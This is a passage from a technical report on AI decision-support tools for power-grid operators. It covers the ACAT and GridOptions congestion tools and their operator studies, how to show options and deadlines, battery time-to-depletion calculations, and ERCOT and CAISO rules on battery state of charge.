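Abbas and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a sequence of observations, to follow participants second by second. They report an accuracy of 95.8 percent in the cooling fault, with some warnings well before the failure. They propose that the system could then offer to take control and do so if the operator confirms. This is awkward because the approval would come from the person the system has just classified as unlikely to cope. For a serious action, a supervisor might also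 have to approve.

### From students in a chemical plant to grid operators

As in a grid control room, participants in the Turin experiments had to choose among alarms, find a procedure, use a backup that started slowly, and coordinate with a supervisor and a field operator. The resemblance is closest for errors caused by missing information, because even an experienced chemical plant or grid operator cannot know how long to wait if the answer depends on conditions that only the AI has calculated.

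The size of the AI's benefit is much less likely to carry over. Most participants had about an hour of preparation and little experience of control rooms, and Amazu and colleagues acknowledge that real operators might respond differently. Experienced grid operators already skip many steps, so a shortened procedure may save them less time. They may also be less willing to use it. Abbas and colleagues noticed that participants who knew the industry better tended to prefer the written procedures, though they based this on a handful of people. Studies of explained automation with nuclear operators are closer to professional practice, but they too concern a plant rather than a grid.

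A grid's layout also changes constantly. The developers in Turin could prepare their AI for three known faults in a methanol tank with fixed piping, and even then they could not model the whole process for the hardest fault.

Experience could make some of the observed errors worse. A student who sees no result after two minutes may suspect their own mistake, while a veteran who has started the same turbine hundreds of times may suspect the AI. If the start is slower than usual because the turbine is cold, the message has to include that reason.

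## Recommended actions for overloaded lines: GridOptions and ACAT

Congestion occurs when the power on a line or transformer approaches or exceeds what the equipment can safely carry. Researchers have tried two AI tools for relieving congestion, with participants who, unlike the students in Turin, know power grids. ACAT, an experimental tool from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, recommends one sequence of actions. GridOptions, which the Dutch transmission company TenneT uses in its control room, offers several strategies for the operator to choose from.

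### Why switching a substation can relieve a line

Power divides among all the available routes, with more of it taking those with lower impedance, or opposition to alternating current, so operators cannot send it down a line of their choosing. Lines meet in a substation at heavy conductors called busbars, and a switch called a busbar coupler joins two busbars. Operators can change the routes by opening the coupler, which splits one junction into two.

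Suppose two solar parks, each producing 60 MW, feed a substation from which two lines run to a city. Each line can carry 70 MW. When the substation's coupler is closed, both parks feed both lines. The first line has half the impedance of the second, so it carries 80 of the 120 MW, 14 percent over its limit, while the second carries 40 MW. If the operator opens the coupler so that each park feeds its own line, both lines carry 60 MW. Neither park has to cut its output, but each now depends on a single line.

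The main alternative is redispatch, which means paying power producers to change their output. Redispatch is slow because it requires lengthy communication with outside companies, according to Koster's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), which is based partly on two half-shifts in a TenneT control room.

Any new arrangement should also withstand a contingency, meaning the failure of a grid element. Operators call the intact grid N-0 and the grid with one element missing N-1. According to Koster, they sometimes let the N-1 loading reach 100 to 120 percent for a while, knowing that a line would overload if a particular element failed. They have slightly more leeway with overhead lines than with buried cables, which cool less easily.

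Good substation arrangements are hard to find by hand because there are so many possibilities. Nine substations with only four possible arrangements each would give the grid 4⁹, or 262,144, arrangements. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (Bastianel, Ergun and Roald, 2026) describes a full search as impractical for operators in real time.

### ACAT: one participant and seven faults

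In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested the Artificial Intelligence-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT), an early prototype that could handle line and transformer failures on one grid with a fixed layout. The results therefore record what went wrong with an early tool and are a poor guide to what current tools can do.

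The developers simulated the grid under many levels of demand and generation, ran contingency analysis on each case, and trained a neural network on the results. When a new problem arose, an algorithm compared the grid's condition with known stable conditions and worked out a series of actions to bring the grid to a safe state. The neural network then checked whether those actions would cause further violations. A large monitor displayed the advice as text.

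The researchers tested ACAT in PNNL's replica control room with one participant, whom they describe as a representative user. After training on a standard model grid, the participant worked through seven scenarios, each with and without ACAT, and never saw the same scenario twice in one day. The participant always had a paper operations manual and could ignore ACAT's advice.

The table gives the time to a solution in seconds and a score for the size of the intervention, which adds up switching actions and changes in generation. A lower score means less disturbance to the grid. When the participant repeated a scenario without ACAT, the table uses the first attempt.

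| Scenario | Time without ACAT | Time with ACAT | Intervention without | Intervention with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage, north (easy) | 591 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| High voltage, west (easy) | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
| Lost line, west (easy) | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
| Lost transformer, south (medium) | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| Lost line, north (medium) | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Lost transformer, west (medium) | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
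| Analysis program fails (hard) | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

The zero comes from a scenario that the participant solved from memory. It illustrates the main difficulty with these figures, which is that the second run of each scenario benefited from practice. The run with ACAT was slower in four scenarios, but in three of those it was the first run.

The two lost transformers are more informative because practice cannot explain the differences in time between the runs with and without ACAT. In the south, the run with ACAT came second and still took almost twice as long, just over 15 minutes, but the participant disturbed the grid half as much. In the west, the run with ACAT came first and took half as long. However, the participant tested a complete solution in a study copy of the grid, then applied only some of its actions, confident that they would be enough. This left the grid further outside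 its limits than the run without ACAT had. In these two cases, a developer who measured only speed would have concluded that ACAT helped only in the west.

In the hard scenario, the conventional contingency analysis program could not reach a solution, so the participant used the manual alone in one run and the manual with ACAT in the other. The participant brought the grid almost or entirely within its limits both times. Even in this scenario, the participant trusted the manual more than ACAT.

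Trust in ACAT was generally low, averaging between 1.73 and 2.29 on a five-point scale in five of the seven scenarios, compared with 3.00 to 3.33 for the written procedures. The participant had not used ACAT long enough to learn how reliable it was, which may explain some of the distrust. A heart monitor showed signs of greater mental effort with ACAT in three scenarios, though the participant's own workload ratings barely differed.

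The participant's complaints are more useful than the scores. Interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it. One easily fixed reason was that ACAT identified places by their numbers in the computer model, whereas operators know substations by name.

A deeper problem was that ACAT often recommended load shedding, which the manual allowed only for the most serious violations, and did not suggest switching a line or starting an idle power station. The participant resolved every scenario without cutting off anyone's power. An operator who receives a drastic recommendation needs to know why milder actions are not enough. The alert could show, for instance, that starting the nearest generator would still leave the voltage at 88 percent of normal. If the tool has not evaluated that option, the operator needs to know that too.

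### How GridOptions finds its strategies

Grid congestion in the Netherlands has led TenneT to refuse new connections, postpone maintenance and spend more on redispatch. The first version of GridOptions covers part of the 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations, in an area where cheap land has attracted many solar parks. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, defines a strategy as a schedule of how the substations are arranged at each hour of a day.

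The tool has five aims. Two concern security: low loading on the intact grid and low loading after any single failure. The others keep the plan simple, with few changes during the day, few open couplers and few switching actions at each change. The search works as follows:

1. The program discards arrangements in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid. This would rule out the solar park example above. It then estimates the flows in every remaining arrangement at every hour, using a fast, simplified calculation.
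2. It keeps the arrangements that stay within limits for the longest stretches of the day, and makes sure that every hour has several to choose from.
3. It treats the day as a map on which each point is one arrangement at one hour. Moving to the next hour has a cost, and the program finds the cheapest route from the start of the day to the end.
4. It repeats the third step with many random sets of weights for the five aims.
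5. It groups the resulting strategies by the substations they use and picks the best few from each group, usually 20 to 30 in all.
6. It checks those few with the full simulation software that the control room already uses.

The weights determine which strategy looks cheapest. With only two of the five aims, the cost of a step is

cost = w₁ × loading + w₂ × switching

Suppose that leaving the substations alone gives a loading of 0.98 and no switching, while opening one coupler gives a loading of 0.80 and one switching action. The program picks the option with the lower weighted sum of loading and switching actions. With weights of 0.9 on loading and 0.1 on switching, the sum is 0.88 for staying and 0.82 for switching, so the program switches. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the sums are 0.69 and 0.86, so it stays. Either answer can be right, depending on whether the operators care more about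 loading or simplicity.

*Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) defines the Pareto front, or set of best compromises, as the solutions that no other solution can improve on in one respect without doing worse in another. The program can find these solutions but has no basis for choosing among them, which is the technical reason for showing operators more than one.

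Viebahn and colleagues explain that twenty or thirty new strategies a day were too many, because operators must thoroughly understand each one before using it, and that the full search took too long. In the first deployment, GridOptions therefore tested a fixed shortlist against each day's forecast. The developers planned to update the shortlist about once a month, after going through new strategies with the operators.

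The shortlist gives up an unknown amount of quality in exchange for familiarity. Bastianel and colleagues propose a method for picking a small set of arrangements that captures the economic benefit across a range of conditions, which supports the idea. But *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), which tests a search program on data from European grids, reports very different results for different moments on the same grid. A shortlist might therefore lack the best answer on an unusual day, when operators most need help.

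Viebahn and colleagues report that simple strategies often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. In one example, switching two substations in the morning removed almost all of the day's overloads. They left a systematic analysis of many congested days to a later article, so these figures show what the tool can achieve but not how often it does so.

### What the operator sees

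Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, recorded operators using GridOptions and divided the work into 20 small steps. They fall into six stages:

| Stage | On the screen | What the operator works out |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The available days and forecast versions | Which data to use |
| Find the problem | The default strategy, with the highest loading at each hour and warning colours | Which hours are congested |
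| Examine it | Each overloaded element and its loading | Whether to act |
| Compare | The same hourly table for other strategies, with the number of substations changed and couplers open | Which strategy looks best |
| Check | Detailed loadings under that strategy | Whether any overload remains |
| Prepare | A drawing of each substation | Which switches to change |

The default strategy leaves every coupler closed, which in effect means doing nothing, and operators prefer it whenever it is safe. It appears in the same format as the other strategies, so an operator can see what each action would improve, for example that two switching actions would remove three red hours.

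The developers also designed the tool to mark equipment that operators cannot switch remotely, which affects how long a strategy takes. Their description of the dashboard doesn't mention a range for the forecast, a latest decision time or an approval requirement. These omissions matter less the evening before an overload, when operators first used the tool, than they would an hour before.

### The 2025 evaluation

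All eight senior operators who used GridOptions took part in the evaluation, but only three of them completed the usability and workload questionnaires.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |

Task success measured whether operators could complete 11 small tasks, with partial credit for those who needed help. Four operators needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, two asked for help more often, and nobody failed. This is good evidence that TenneT's senior operators can use the dashboard, but the tasks did not measure whether they chose good strategies.

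The usability and workload scores are weaker evidence. The researchers picked two of the three operators because they had excelled at the tasks, and the third for having done less well. A workload of zero means the tool seemed effortless to three people in a test session. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that a more stressful situation might give a different result.

The trust score combines several attitudes. The operators had little experience with AI and were neutral about relying on it, but they thought it could help them. This moderate trust may be healthy in people who must check a new tool's advice.

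No test included a poor recommendation, so the evaluation doesn't show whether operators would notice one or whether comparing several strategies protects them from over-reliance. If all of the strategies used the same wrong forecast, they could all be poor and still look excellent in every column. Koster watched an operator deal with an overload that the forecast had missed because a facility had declared an output of 0 MW but was producing 70 MW.

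Operators sometimes skipped the substation drawings because they already knew the switching actions. This is efficient with a fixed shortlist. But if TenneT changed a strategy and kept its name, an operator who skipped the drawing could order the old actions. The display should therefore mark any changes since the operator last used the strategy.

Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues put doubtful options to operators more directly in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (2026). They showed operators grid arrangements, asked "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" and turned the answers into rules for future search programs. These rules should remove some impractical recommendations before anyone sees them. But the question invited criticism, and operators with an overload to fix and a plausible plan on the screen may be less critical.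 The study collected reasons for rejecting plans and did not test decisions made with a working tool.

### Evidence for and against, or one answer

Viebahn and colleagues describe GridOptions as a form of evaluative AI, which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023. Evaluative AI gives people evidence for and against several options, rather than a single recommendation to accept or reject, so that they have to use their own judgement. They can also consider facts that the tool lacks, such as the presence of a maintenance crew in a substation where it suggests switching.

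The ACAT test fits part of this argument. ACAT gave only one answer, which included load shedding, and the participant distrusted it. A second option without load shedding might have been useful. But ACAT's advice was poor partly because it left out common actions, and several options from the same narrow range would have taken longer to read without being any better.

GridOptions only partly follows Miller's approach. It shows how each strategy performs, but operators cannot use it to test their own ideas. This is a limitation because those ideas may include something the search left out.

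The argument against offering operators several actions is that comparing them takes time. The participant in the ACAT test found even one recommendation slow to interpret, and under the test's manual, operators had 15 minutes to correct the most serious low voltages. Koster observed eight TenneT operators and found that during congestion they focused on the immediate problem, sometimes watching only the bar charts of line loading. Extra information about long-term matters did not help them then. Experts under pressure also tend to consider one option at a time, as Klein found with firefighters.

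Some decisions may be needed too quickly for a person to make them. Swissgrid (2026), the Swiss transmission company, describes an AI tool that automatically selects and activates control energy, the reserve that keeps generation equal to demand, while operators keep an overview. This example gives little support for automating congestion decisions, because activating control energy is frequent and routine, whereas splitting a substation can leave part of the grid less secure.

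An overload that Koster observed complicates the case for recommending a single action. At 110 percent loading, the operator waited and prepared a backup plan. At 120 percent, the operator tested two ways of switching the grid, but neither worked. Redispatch was too slow and a forced shutdown was too risky. The operator then isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but left the grid unable to survive another failure. For a lasting solution, the operator arranged redispatch with two producers.

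The operator considered alternatives one after another during the emergency. A tool that had already tested the two switching options could have saved that work by listing them as ruled out. It would have had to use live readings, because the forecast showed no overload. A review by NESO found that existing tools of this kind are still too slow for use within the day when they run the more exact flow calculations. It also found that their minimal interfaces make them less effective in control rooms.

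### One plan now, several for later

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose a redesign of GridOptions in which the number of plans depends on the time available. Weather forecasts may disagree the day before, so the operator and the AI prepare a family of plans for each scenario without committing to any. On the day itself, they build a set of staggered plans, from a light intervention to a more drastic one, and the system alerts the operator if the forecast goes beyond what those plans can handle. In real time, they aim for a single plan.

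The real-time design involves the operator in choosing that plan. In the worked scenario, the operator first looks at plans already prepared, then asks for a new calculation limited to one region and to less than five minutes. The tool shows the results with their trade-offs, and the operator chooses. The earlier planning and the operator's limits leave fewer options to compare when time is short.

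This is a sensible answer to both arguments, but it is still only a design. Koster reviewed an earlier version with two experts, a control room researcher and the lead engineer of the optimisation tool, because staff shortages made it impractical to involve operators. Both considered it feasible. The engineer questioned how much control operators needed and thought the optimisation should ideally run by itself once somebody had set its limits. A test could settle part of that disagreement by including plans with a hidden fault and comparing how often operators catch it when they are shown one plan and when they are shown several.

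In this invented example, it is 13:00. The forecast shows that if Line 5 fails at any time from 15:00, Line 4 will carry 115 percent of its limit.

| | Split North substation | Cut solar output by 40 MW | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload on Line 4 if Line 5 fails | 3% | None | 15% |
| Switching steps | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Time to effect after approval | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | None |
| Reversible | Yes, in 10 minutes | Yes, in 40 minutes, but the payment is lost | Yes, while another option remains |
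| Approval needed | Senior operator (5 minutes) | Senior operator and solar company (20 minutes) | None |
| Latest decision time | 14:45 | 14:00 | None |

The operator can reasonably wait at 13:00 because, as Koster found, changes in weather or market prices sometimes remove congestion without any action. But at 14:00 the operator loses the only option that removes the whole overload. The decision then depends on whether a 3 percent overload would be acceptable if Line 5 failed. It may be acceptable on an overhead line in cool weather, but the operator would have more reason to pay for the solar cut if the overloaded line were a buried cable.

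After 14:00 the solar cut should stay in the table, marked as too late for 15:00, because it could still help later in the afternoon. The approval row can also change. For example, in TenneT's emergency state, operators can order a producer to reduce output without its consent.

An operator can compare two actions and the choice of doing nothing in a minute or two. None of these studies tested how many options operators can handle, so three is a judgement, supported mainly by TenneT's experience that 20 or 30 unfamiliar strategies were too many. The options should also differ in kind, because three ways of splitting the same substation would leave the operator with no alternative if a switch there failed to open.

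Now suppose the operator chose to do nothing and Line 5 trips at 15:10. Line 4 is overloaded, and every minute spent comparing options prolongs the risk. The alert should shrink to one plan:

> **Line 4 has been at 115%** since Line 5 tripped at 15:10. The recommended action is to **split North substation**. This takes two switching steps and, 10 minutes after approval, brings Line 4 to 103%. The senior operator's approval is needed now. Splitting South substation would not help, and a solar cut would take an hour. The tool will not switch anything. These readings are from 15:11.

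The two sentences about South substation and the solar cut take a few seconds to read, and they spare the operator testing one option that will fail and another that will come too late. They also let the operator check the tool quickly. For example, an operator who knows that the solar company can respond in ten minutes today has reason to question the plan.

After the split takes effect, the display can show several options again, because the operator then has time to compare ways of removing the last 3 percent.

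## Time to depletion: how long a battery can keep supplying the grid

Operators who compare remedies for an overloaded line need to know how long each remedy takes. When a battery is supplying part of the grid, they also need to know its time to depletion, which is how long the charge will last at the present or forecast rate of use. Someone has to calculate this time because no sensor measures it, and some of the numbers needed come from the battery's owner.

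### Why a percentage is not enough

Power is the rate at which a battery delivers electricity, in megawatts (MW). Energy is the total amount it delivers, in megawatt-hours (MWh), so a battery that supplies 80 MW for two hours delivers 160 MWh. The state of charge is the energy the battery still holds, expressed in MWh or as a percentage of its capacity. Owners normally stop discharging at a minimum charge above zero, for example to protect the cells.

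A display that reads "35%" doesn't show the battery's size, minimum charge or present output. The table assumes a minimum charge of 5 percent and a 5 percent energy loss on the way to the grid.

| Capacity | Output | Time from 35% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 MWh | 20 MW | 5 hours 42 minutes |
| 400 MWh | 80 MW | 86 minutes |
| 400 MWh | 100 MW | 68 minutes |
| 100 MWh | 80 MW | 21 minutes |

### The calculation

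time to depletion = (charge − minimum charge) × capacity × discharge efficiency ÷ output

Discharge efficiency is the share of the stored energy that reaches the grid. Battery 2, from the opening example, has a capacity of 400 MWh, a charge of 35 percent, a minimum of 5 percent, an efficiency of 95 percent and an output of 80 MW:

(0.35 − 0.05) × 400 MWh × 0.95 = 114 MWh

114 MWh ÷ 80 MW = 1.425 hours, or about 86 minutes

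Both the efficiency and the minimum can cause mistakes. If the owner has already subtracted the loss from the reported charge, the formula subtracts it twice, and the true answer is 90 minutes. The equations in *Impact of Energy Storage Resource (ESR) State of Charge (SOC)* (Skiles, 2026), a set of slides from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, subtract discharged energy from the charge without adding any loss. A designer has to find out whether the reported charge already accounts for the loss.

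The minimum matters because an owner may have promised part of the charge to the grid as a reserve. If Battery 2 also had to hold 20 MW ready for an hour, it would need to hold back 20 MWh, and the remaining 94 MWh would last only about 70 minutes. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2026), which contains its procedure for calling on reserves, makes a similar deduction when estimating what batteries can supply.

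The formula also assumes constant output. If forecasters expect demand to rise from 80 to 100 MW at 15:00, the program has to add up the energy step by step. Battery 2 uses 66.7 MWh in the 50 minutes before 15:00. Its remaining 47.3 MWh lasts 28 minutes at 100 MW, so the battery can supply the grid for 78 minutes in total.

The charge itself is also uncertain. A control system cannot measure it as directly as the level in a fuel tank, so it estimates the charge from voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate could be wrong by 3 percentage points either way, Battery 2 might last 77 minutes (at 32 percent) or 94 minutes (at 38 percent). An error of 3 points is a tenth of the charge that the battery can use.

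### From depletion to a deadline

The latest decision time comes from working backwards. The gas turbine needs 30 minutes to start and the approval takes 10:

77 − 30 − 10 = 37 minutes after 14:10, or 14:47

Half an hour is a realistic time for a power station to start. In Texas, ERCOT's procedure requires a station that sells a particular reserve while switched off to be able to reach the promised output within 30 minutes of an instruction.

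The calculation uses the early end of the range because acting too late does far more harm than acting too early. With the central estimate of 86 minutes, the deadline would be 14:56. If the operator acted then and the charge were really 32 percent, the battery would run out at 15:27 and the turbine would not be ready until 15:36, leaving 80 MW of demand unsupplied for nine minutes. If the operator acts at 14:47 and the charge is really 38 percent, the turbine is ready 17 minutes before it is needed, which wastes some fuel.

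If the range is very wide, operators who act on its early end will start turbines unnecessarily and may learn to ignore the deadline. The range should therefore correspond to a stated risk, such as a 1 in 20 chance that the battery runs out before the early end, and engineers should check it against past discharges.

It should also include every large source of error. The range of 77 to 94 minutes accounts only for uncertainty in the battery's charge. If the output also rose to 100 MW immediately, the low end would be 62 minutes and the deadline would be 14:32.

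The alternative action, cutting demand by 40 MW, also changes the deadline. If the operator gives the ten minutes' notice at 14:10, the battery uses 13.3 MWh before the cut takes effect. The remaining 100.7 MWh lasts another 151 minutes at 40 MW, so the supply lasts about 161 minutes in all. Each minute of delay in making the cut shortens that total by a minute. With the lower charge, the total is 144 minutes, which would move the turbine deadline from 14:47 to 15:54 and could give the operator another hour to decide about the turbine.

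### How Texas came to monitor charge

ERCOT buys reserves, which are generators, batteries and customers kept ready in case a power station fails or a forecast is wrong. In *NPRR Comments and Position Statement*, Woodfin and Seely (2023) explain ERCOT's concern about using batteries as reserves. Battery capacity in Texas had grown from about 150 MW in 2019 to 3,518 MW in July 2023, and batteries provided 65 to 82 percent of two types of reserve. A battery committed to supplying 50 MW for an hour needs 50 MWh at the start of that hour and 25 MWh halfway through. From June to late August 2023, about a quarter of the batteries providing such reserves did not hold enough energy, with a median shortfall of about 7 percent of the hourly obligation.

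Some of these batteries could not deliver power when ERCOT called on them. ERCOT knew of no wider problems as a result, partly because other power plants had supplied the missing power. ERCOT was arguing for its own rule when it gave these figures, but they cover something it could measure.

On 6 September 2023, heat and weak wind forced ERCOT to use reserves from 14:57, and the reserves declined as the sun set (ERCOT, 2023). The grid's frequency then fell, and ERCOT declared the second level of its energy emergency. Minutes before the emergency, batteries had supplied a record 2,172 MW, just under 3 percent of the total (Insurance Journal, 2023).

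ERCOT attributed the emergency to high demand and a transmission constraint, so it is not a case of batteries running out. It better illustrates what batteries are for. On behalf of the battery company Eolian, Smith (2023) argued in *NPRR 1186, Improvements Prior to the RTC+B Project* that batteries can stop a fall in frequency and give other plants time to start and operators time to respond. Operators need to know how long that time is to plan around it.

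ERCOT had proposed a minimum state of charge for every battery that sells reserves. Battery owners objected that no other kind of plant has its fuel monitored in real time, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Revised ERCOT state of charge rules an improvement but still impact availability*. Woodfin and Seely replied that gas and coal plants rarely promise reserves without the fuel to provide them, and must report any fuel shortage. Eolian also warned that batteries would have to hold back energy during an emergency. ERCOT agreed that this could happen in some circumstances and supported a narrow exception.

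The Texas utility commission sent the proposal back in January 2024 because it wanted to remove the section that would have made the minimum charge a compliance requirement (ERCOT, *PUCT Remand of NPRR1186*, 2024). The rest of the proposal took effect on 27 June 2024. It gives ERCOT more information about present and expected charge, but ERCOT does not manage the charge (ERCOT, *Improvements Prior to the RTC+B Project for Better ESR State of Charge*). Owners also have to report each battery's reserve duty for the next hour, and the dispatch software allows for the charge that reserves require (ERCOT, *Additional Details for Implementation of NPRR1186*, 2024).

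### What operators in Texas have in late 2026

Since ERCOT launched a redesigned real-time market on 5 December 2025, its software has treated a battery as one device, with one set of live data and one operating plan, instead of as a generator and a separate customer, according to ERCOT's *RTC+B Battery Overview* (2025). The plan gives the battery's status, its power limits, its minimum and maximum charge, and the charge the owner expects at the start of each hour. When the software dispatches a battery, it checks that the live charge can cover both the energy and the reserves without falling below the minimum.

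Canary Media's *Texas’ energy market redesign could leave battery developers in limbo* reports that Aaron Zubaty of Eolian thinks the new market's charge conditions could keep batteries from competing to provide reserves. The conditions vary by reserve. Utility Dive reports that the commission cut the required duration for one reserve from two hours to one, but kept it at four hours for non-spinning reserve, which includes power stations that are switched off.

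Since 30 May 2026, the control room's procedure for calling on non-spinning reserve has taken batteries' charge into account. As ERCOT (2026) describes it, the software estimates the margin half an hour ahead:

margin = generation available + battery output that the charge can support − reserves to keep − forecast demand

In a simplified version of the control room's instructions, the operator calls on non-spinning reserve when the margin falls below −300 MW, and on more if needed when it falls below −600 MW. The operator makes the final decision. The procedure in ERCOT's committee report sets the first trigger at zero, so the control room's instructions allow a somewhat larger shortfall before the operator acts. Even so, some market participants thought the revised calculation was too cautious.

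The half hour matches the time a switched-off power station may take to respond. The trigger therefore works much like a latest decision time, but it allows no time for approval. A control room where approval takes ten minutes would have to look 40 minutes ahead to get the same protection.

ERCOT also uses a longer duration test, of 45 minutes, in its main measure of fast reserves. The formula in ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2026) counts only the battery output that the charge can sustain for that long. A battery with 30 MWh to spare can sustain 40 MW for 45 minutes, so it counts for no more than 40 MW even if its equipment could deliver 100 MW. ERCOT (2026), another control room procedure, allows operators to test a battery without notice if it is committed to providing non-spinning reserve but reports less charge than it should.

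The latest change adds the total charge of all Texas batteries, along with their total minimum and maximum charge, to a display that updates every ten seconds. The commission approved the change on 5 November 2026, according to ERCOT's *Add Energy Storage Resource (ESR) State of Charge (SOC) Information* (2026). It will take effect once ERCOT builds it, which ERCOT expects to take four to six months.

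The total charge of several batteries can be misleading because it doesn't show how the charge is distributed among them. For example, ten 100 MW batteries might have 1,000 MWh of usable charge between them. If they share it equally, they can supply 1,000 MW for an hour, but if five of them hold all of it, they can supply only 500 MW, though for two hours. The total also doesn't show the charge of the one battery that can reach an isolated area, so an alert about Battery 2 has to use Battery 2's own reading.

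### Three evenings when the planned charge was wrong

In May 2026, ERCOT's planning software recommended starting large amounts of generation on several evenings. The software covers the hours ahead, so it uses the charge that owners plan for their batteries, not the live reading. Many owners had entered the same charge for every hour, which implied that their batteries would not discharge.

Skiles compared the plans with what the batteries did between 19:00 and 22:00, then reran the software with the actual charge. One gigawatt-hour (GWh) is 1,000 MWh.

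| Day and time of study | Planned discharge | Actual discharge | Starts recommended for 20:00–21:00 | Result with actual charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May, 15:00 | 6.2 GWh | 16.6 GWh | 2,700 MW | No starts |
| 12 May, 11:00 | 7.8 GWh | 18.5 GWh | 8,400 MW | Far fewer |
| 28 May, 06:00 | 7.1 GWh | 17.7 GWh | 4,600 MW | Far fewer |

On 28 May the software recommended every switched-off unit that was available and still calculated a shortage. Nothing was wrong with its arithmetic.

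The reruns make the software look somewhat better than it would have in real use, because they rely on the evening's actual charge, which nobody could have known at six in the morning. Skiles also notes that starting any power stations would have changed how the batteries behaved. Still, the batteries discharged more than twice as much as planned on all three days, a gap too large to blame on ordinary forecasting error.

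This error was on the safe side because it led to too many starts. A plan that overstated the charge would lead to too few, and the operator would learn of the shortage when the battery stopped. An alert should therefore say whether its charge figure is a live measurement or an owner's plan, and a tool could flag any plan that stays flat through the evening, when batteries usually discharge. ERCOT intends to review the faulty plans with the companies that submitted them, and to consider changing its tools or rules if that doesn't work.

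### California's batteries and their schedules

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, depends on batteries even more. By December 2024 it had 13,000 MW of batteries, about 26 times as much as the roughly 500 MW of 2020, according to CAISO's *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025). By mid-2026 the total had reached 17,400 MW, according to ESS News' *Gridmatic study shows big gap in grid-scale battery performance in California* (2026).

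Singhal and Ela (2019) explain that a 2018 federal order requires grid operators such as CAISO to let owners manage their batteries' charge. Owners earn money by selling energy when the price is high, which may leave less for an emergency later. Hildebrandt (2025), in *Department of Market Monitoring Update*, reports that most of the battery capacity CAISO counts on is available in the most critical hours, but some is unavailable because the batteries hold too little charge.

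CAISO's market monitor has found that a battery may sell energy a day ahead, lack the charge to deliver it and have to buy it back, and that CAISO's rules can compensate the owner for the loss. *DMM Comments on Storage Design and Modeling* (2025) identifies these buybacks as the main source of unwarranted payments of this kind in the real-time market and warns that compensating owners for them weakens the incentive to bid efficiently. A working group was still discussing storage rules in mid-2026. Until the rules change, a schedule showing 80 MW at 19:00 is weak evidence that the battery will have the charge to supply it.

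### Clock time, countdown or range

An estimate of "86 minutes" looks accurate to the minute, but the battery could run out nine minutes earlier or eight minutes later. A real display could round the early end from 77 to 75 minutes and give the deadline as 14:45. It should always round a deadline down, because rounding 14:47 up to 14:50 may put the deadline after the battery has run out.

A clock time, such as "decide by 14:47", suits anything that one person has to pass on to another, because it means the same thing whenever somebody hears it. Suppose the operator phones the shift manager at 14:20 and reads out "86 minutes" from the 14:10 alert. The manager will expect the battery to last until 15:46, ten minutes later than the alert's estimate of 15:36.

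A countdown saves the operator from comparing the deadline with the clock, which is useful in the last few minutes, but it can change suddenly. If the output rises from 80 to 100 MW at 14:20, the time left drops from 76 minutes to 60, and the operator needs to see a reason beside it, such as "output now 100 MW". If the output wavered between 75 and 85 MW and the program recalculated at every reading, the estimate at 14:10 would jump between 91 and 80 minutes. Averaging the output over several minutes would steady the estimate but make it slower to reflect a real change. A countdown that kept running after its data had stopped would repeat the failure of FirstEnergy's charts.

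A range is most useful early on, when the operator is deciding whether to prepare a second remedy. It may stay just as wide as the battery empties. At 80 MW, an error of 3 percentage points in the charge reading shifts the estimate by about nine minutes at any level of charge. At 35 percent charge, that is a tenth of the time left, but at 11 percent the battery has about 17 minutes left and the range is 9 to 26 minutes. By then the operator should act on the 9-minute figure and ask the battery site for a better reading.

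### Evidence on predictive displays

The argument for showing minutes remaining instead of a percentage is mostly arithmetic. Experiments on predictive displays offer some indirect support, but the clearest numbers come from remote driving, a very different task.

*Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* describes a simulator study by Brudnak in which people drove an unmanned vehicle by remote control. A half-second delay cut their speed by 30 percent and increased their deviation from the path by 148 percent. With the same delay, a display that predicted the vehicle's position raised speed by 29 percent and reduced the deviation by 35 percent. Drivers recovered most of their lost speed but still strayed about 60 percent further from the path than they did with no delay. The display predicted the position only half a second ahead, so drivers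 could see almost immediately whether it was right. A grid operator may wait more than an hour to find out whether a depletion forecast was correct, and may have acted on it long before then.

Studies of simulated process plants resemble a control room more closely. In *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators’ performance in process industries*, eleven participants dealt with disturbances in a simulated process. They typically looked at a graph of recent values before making a correction, so people look for the direction of change when it is available. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* compared ways of acknowledging alarms by looking at them. Its participants had to predict which measurements in a simulated chemical plant would set off an alarm, using trend lines marked with the alarm limits. Neither study measured whether people decide sooner or better when a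 display shows the time left.

The Turin experiment comes closest, but its participants received the AI's pressure forecast together with a diagnosis and a procedure, so the effect of the forecast alone is unknown. A direct test would show operators the same falling battery charge as a percentage, as minutes left, or as a deadline, and count how many request the turbine in time. Some runs should include a charge reading that is 3 percentage points too high, since a precise-looking deadline could make operators less likely to question the reading.

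## Showing what the automation is doing: experiments with nuclear operators

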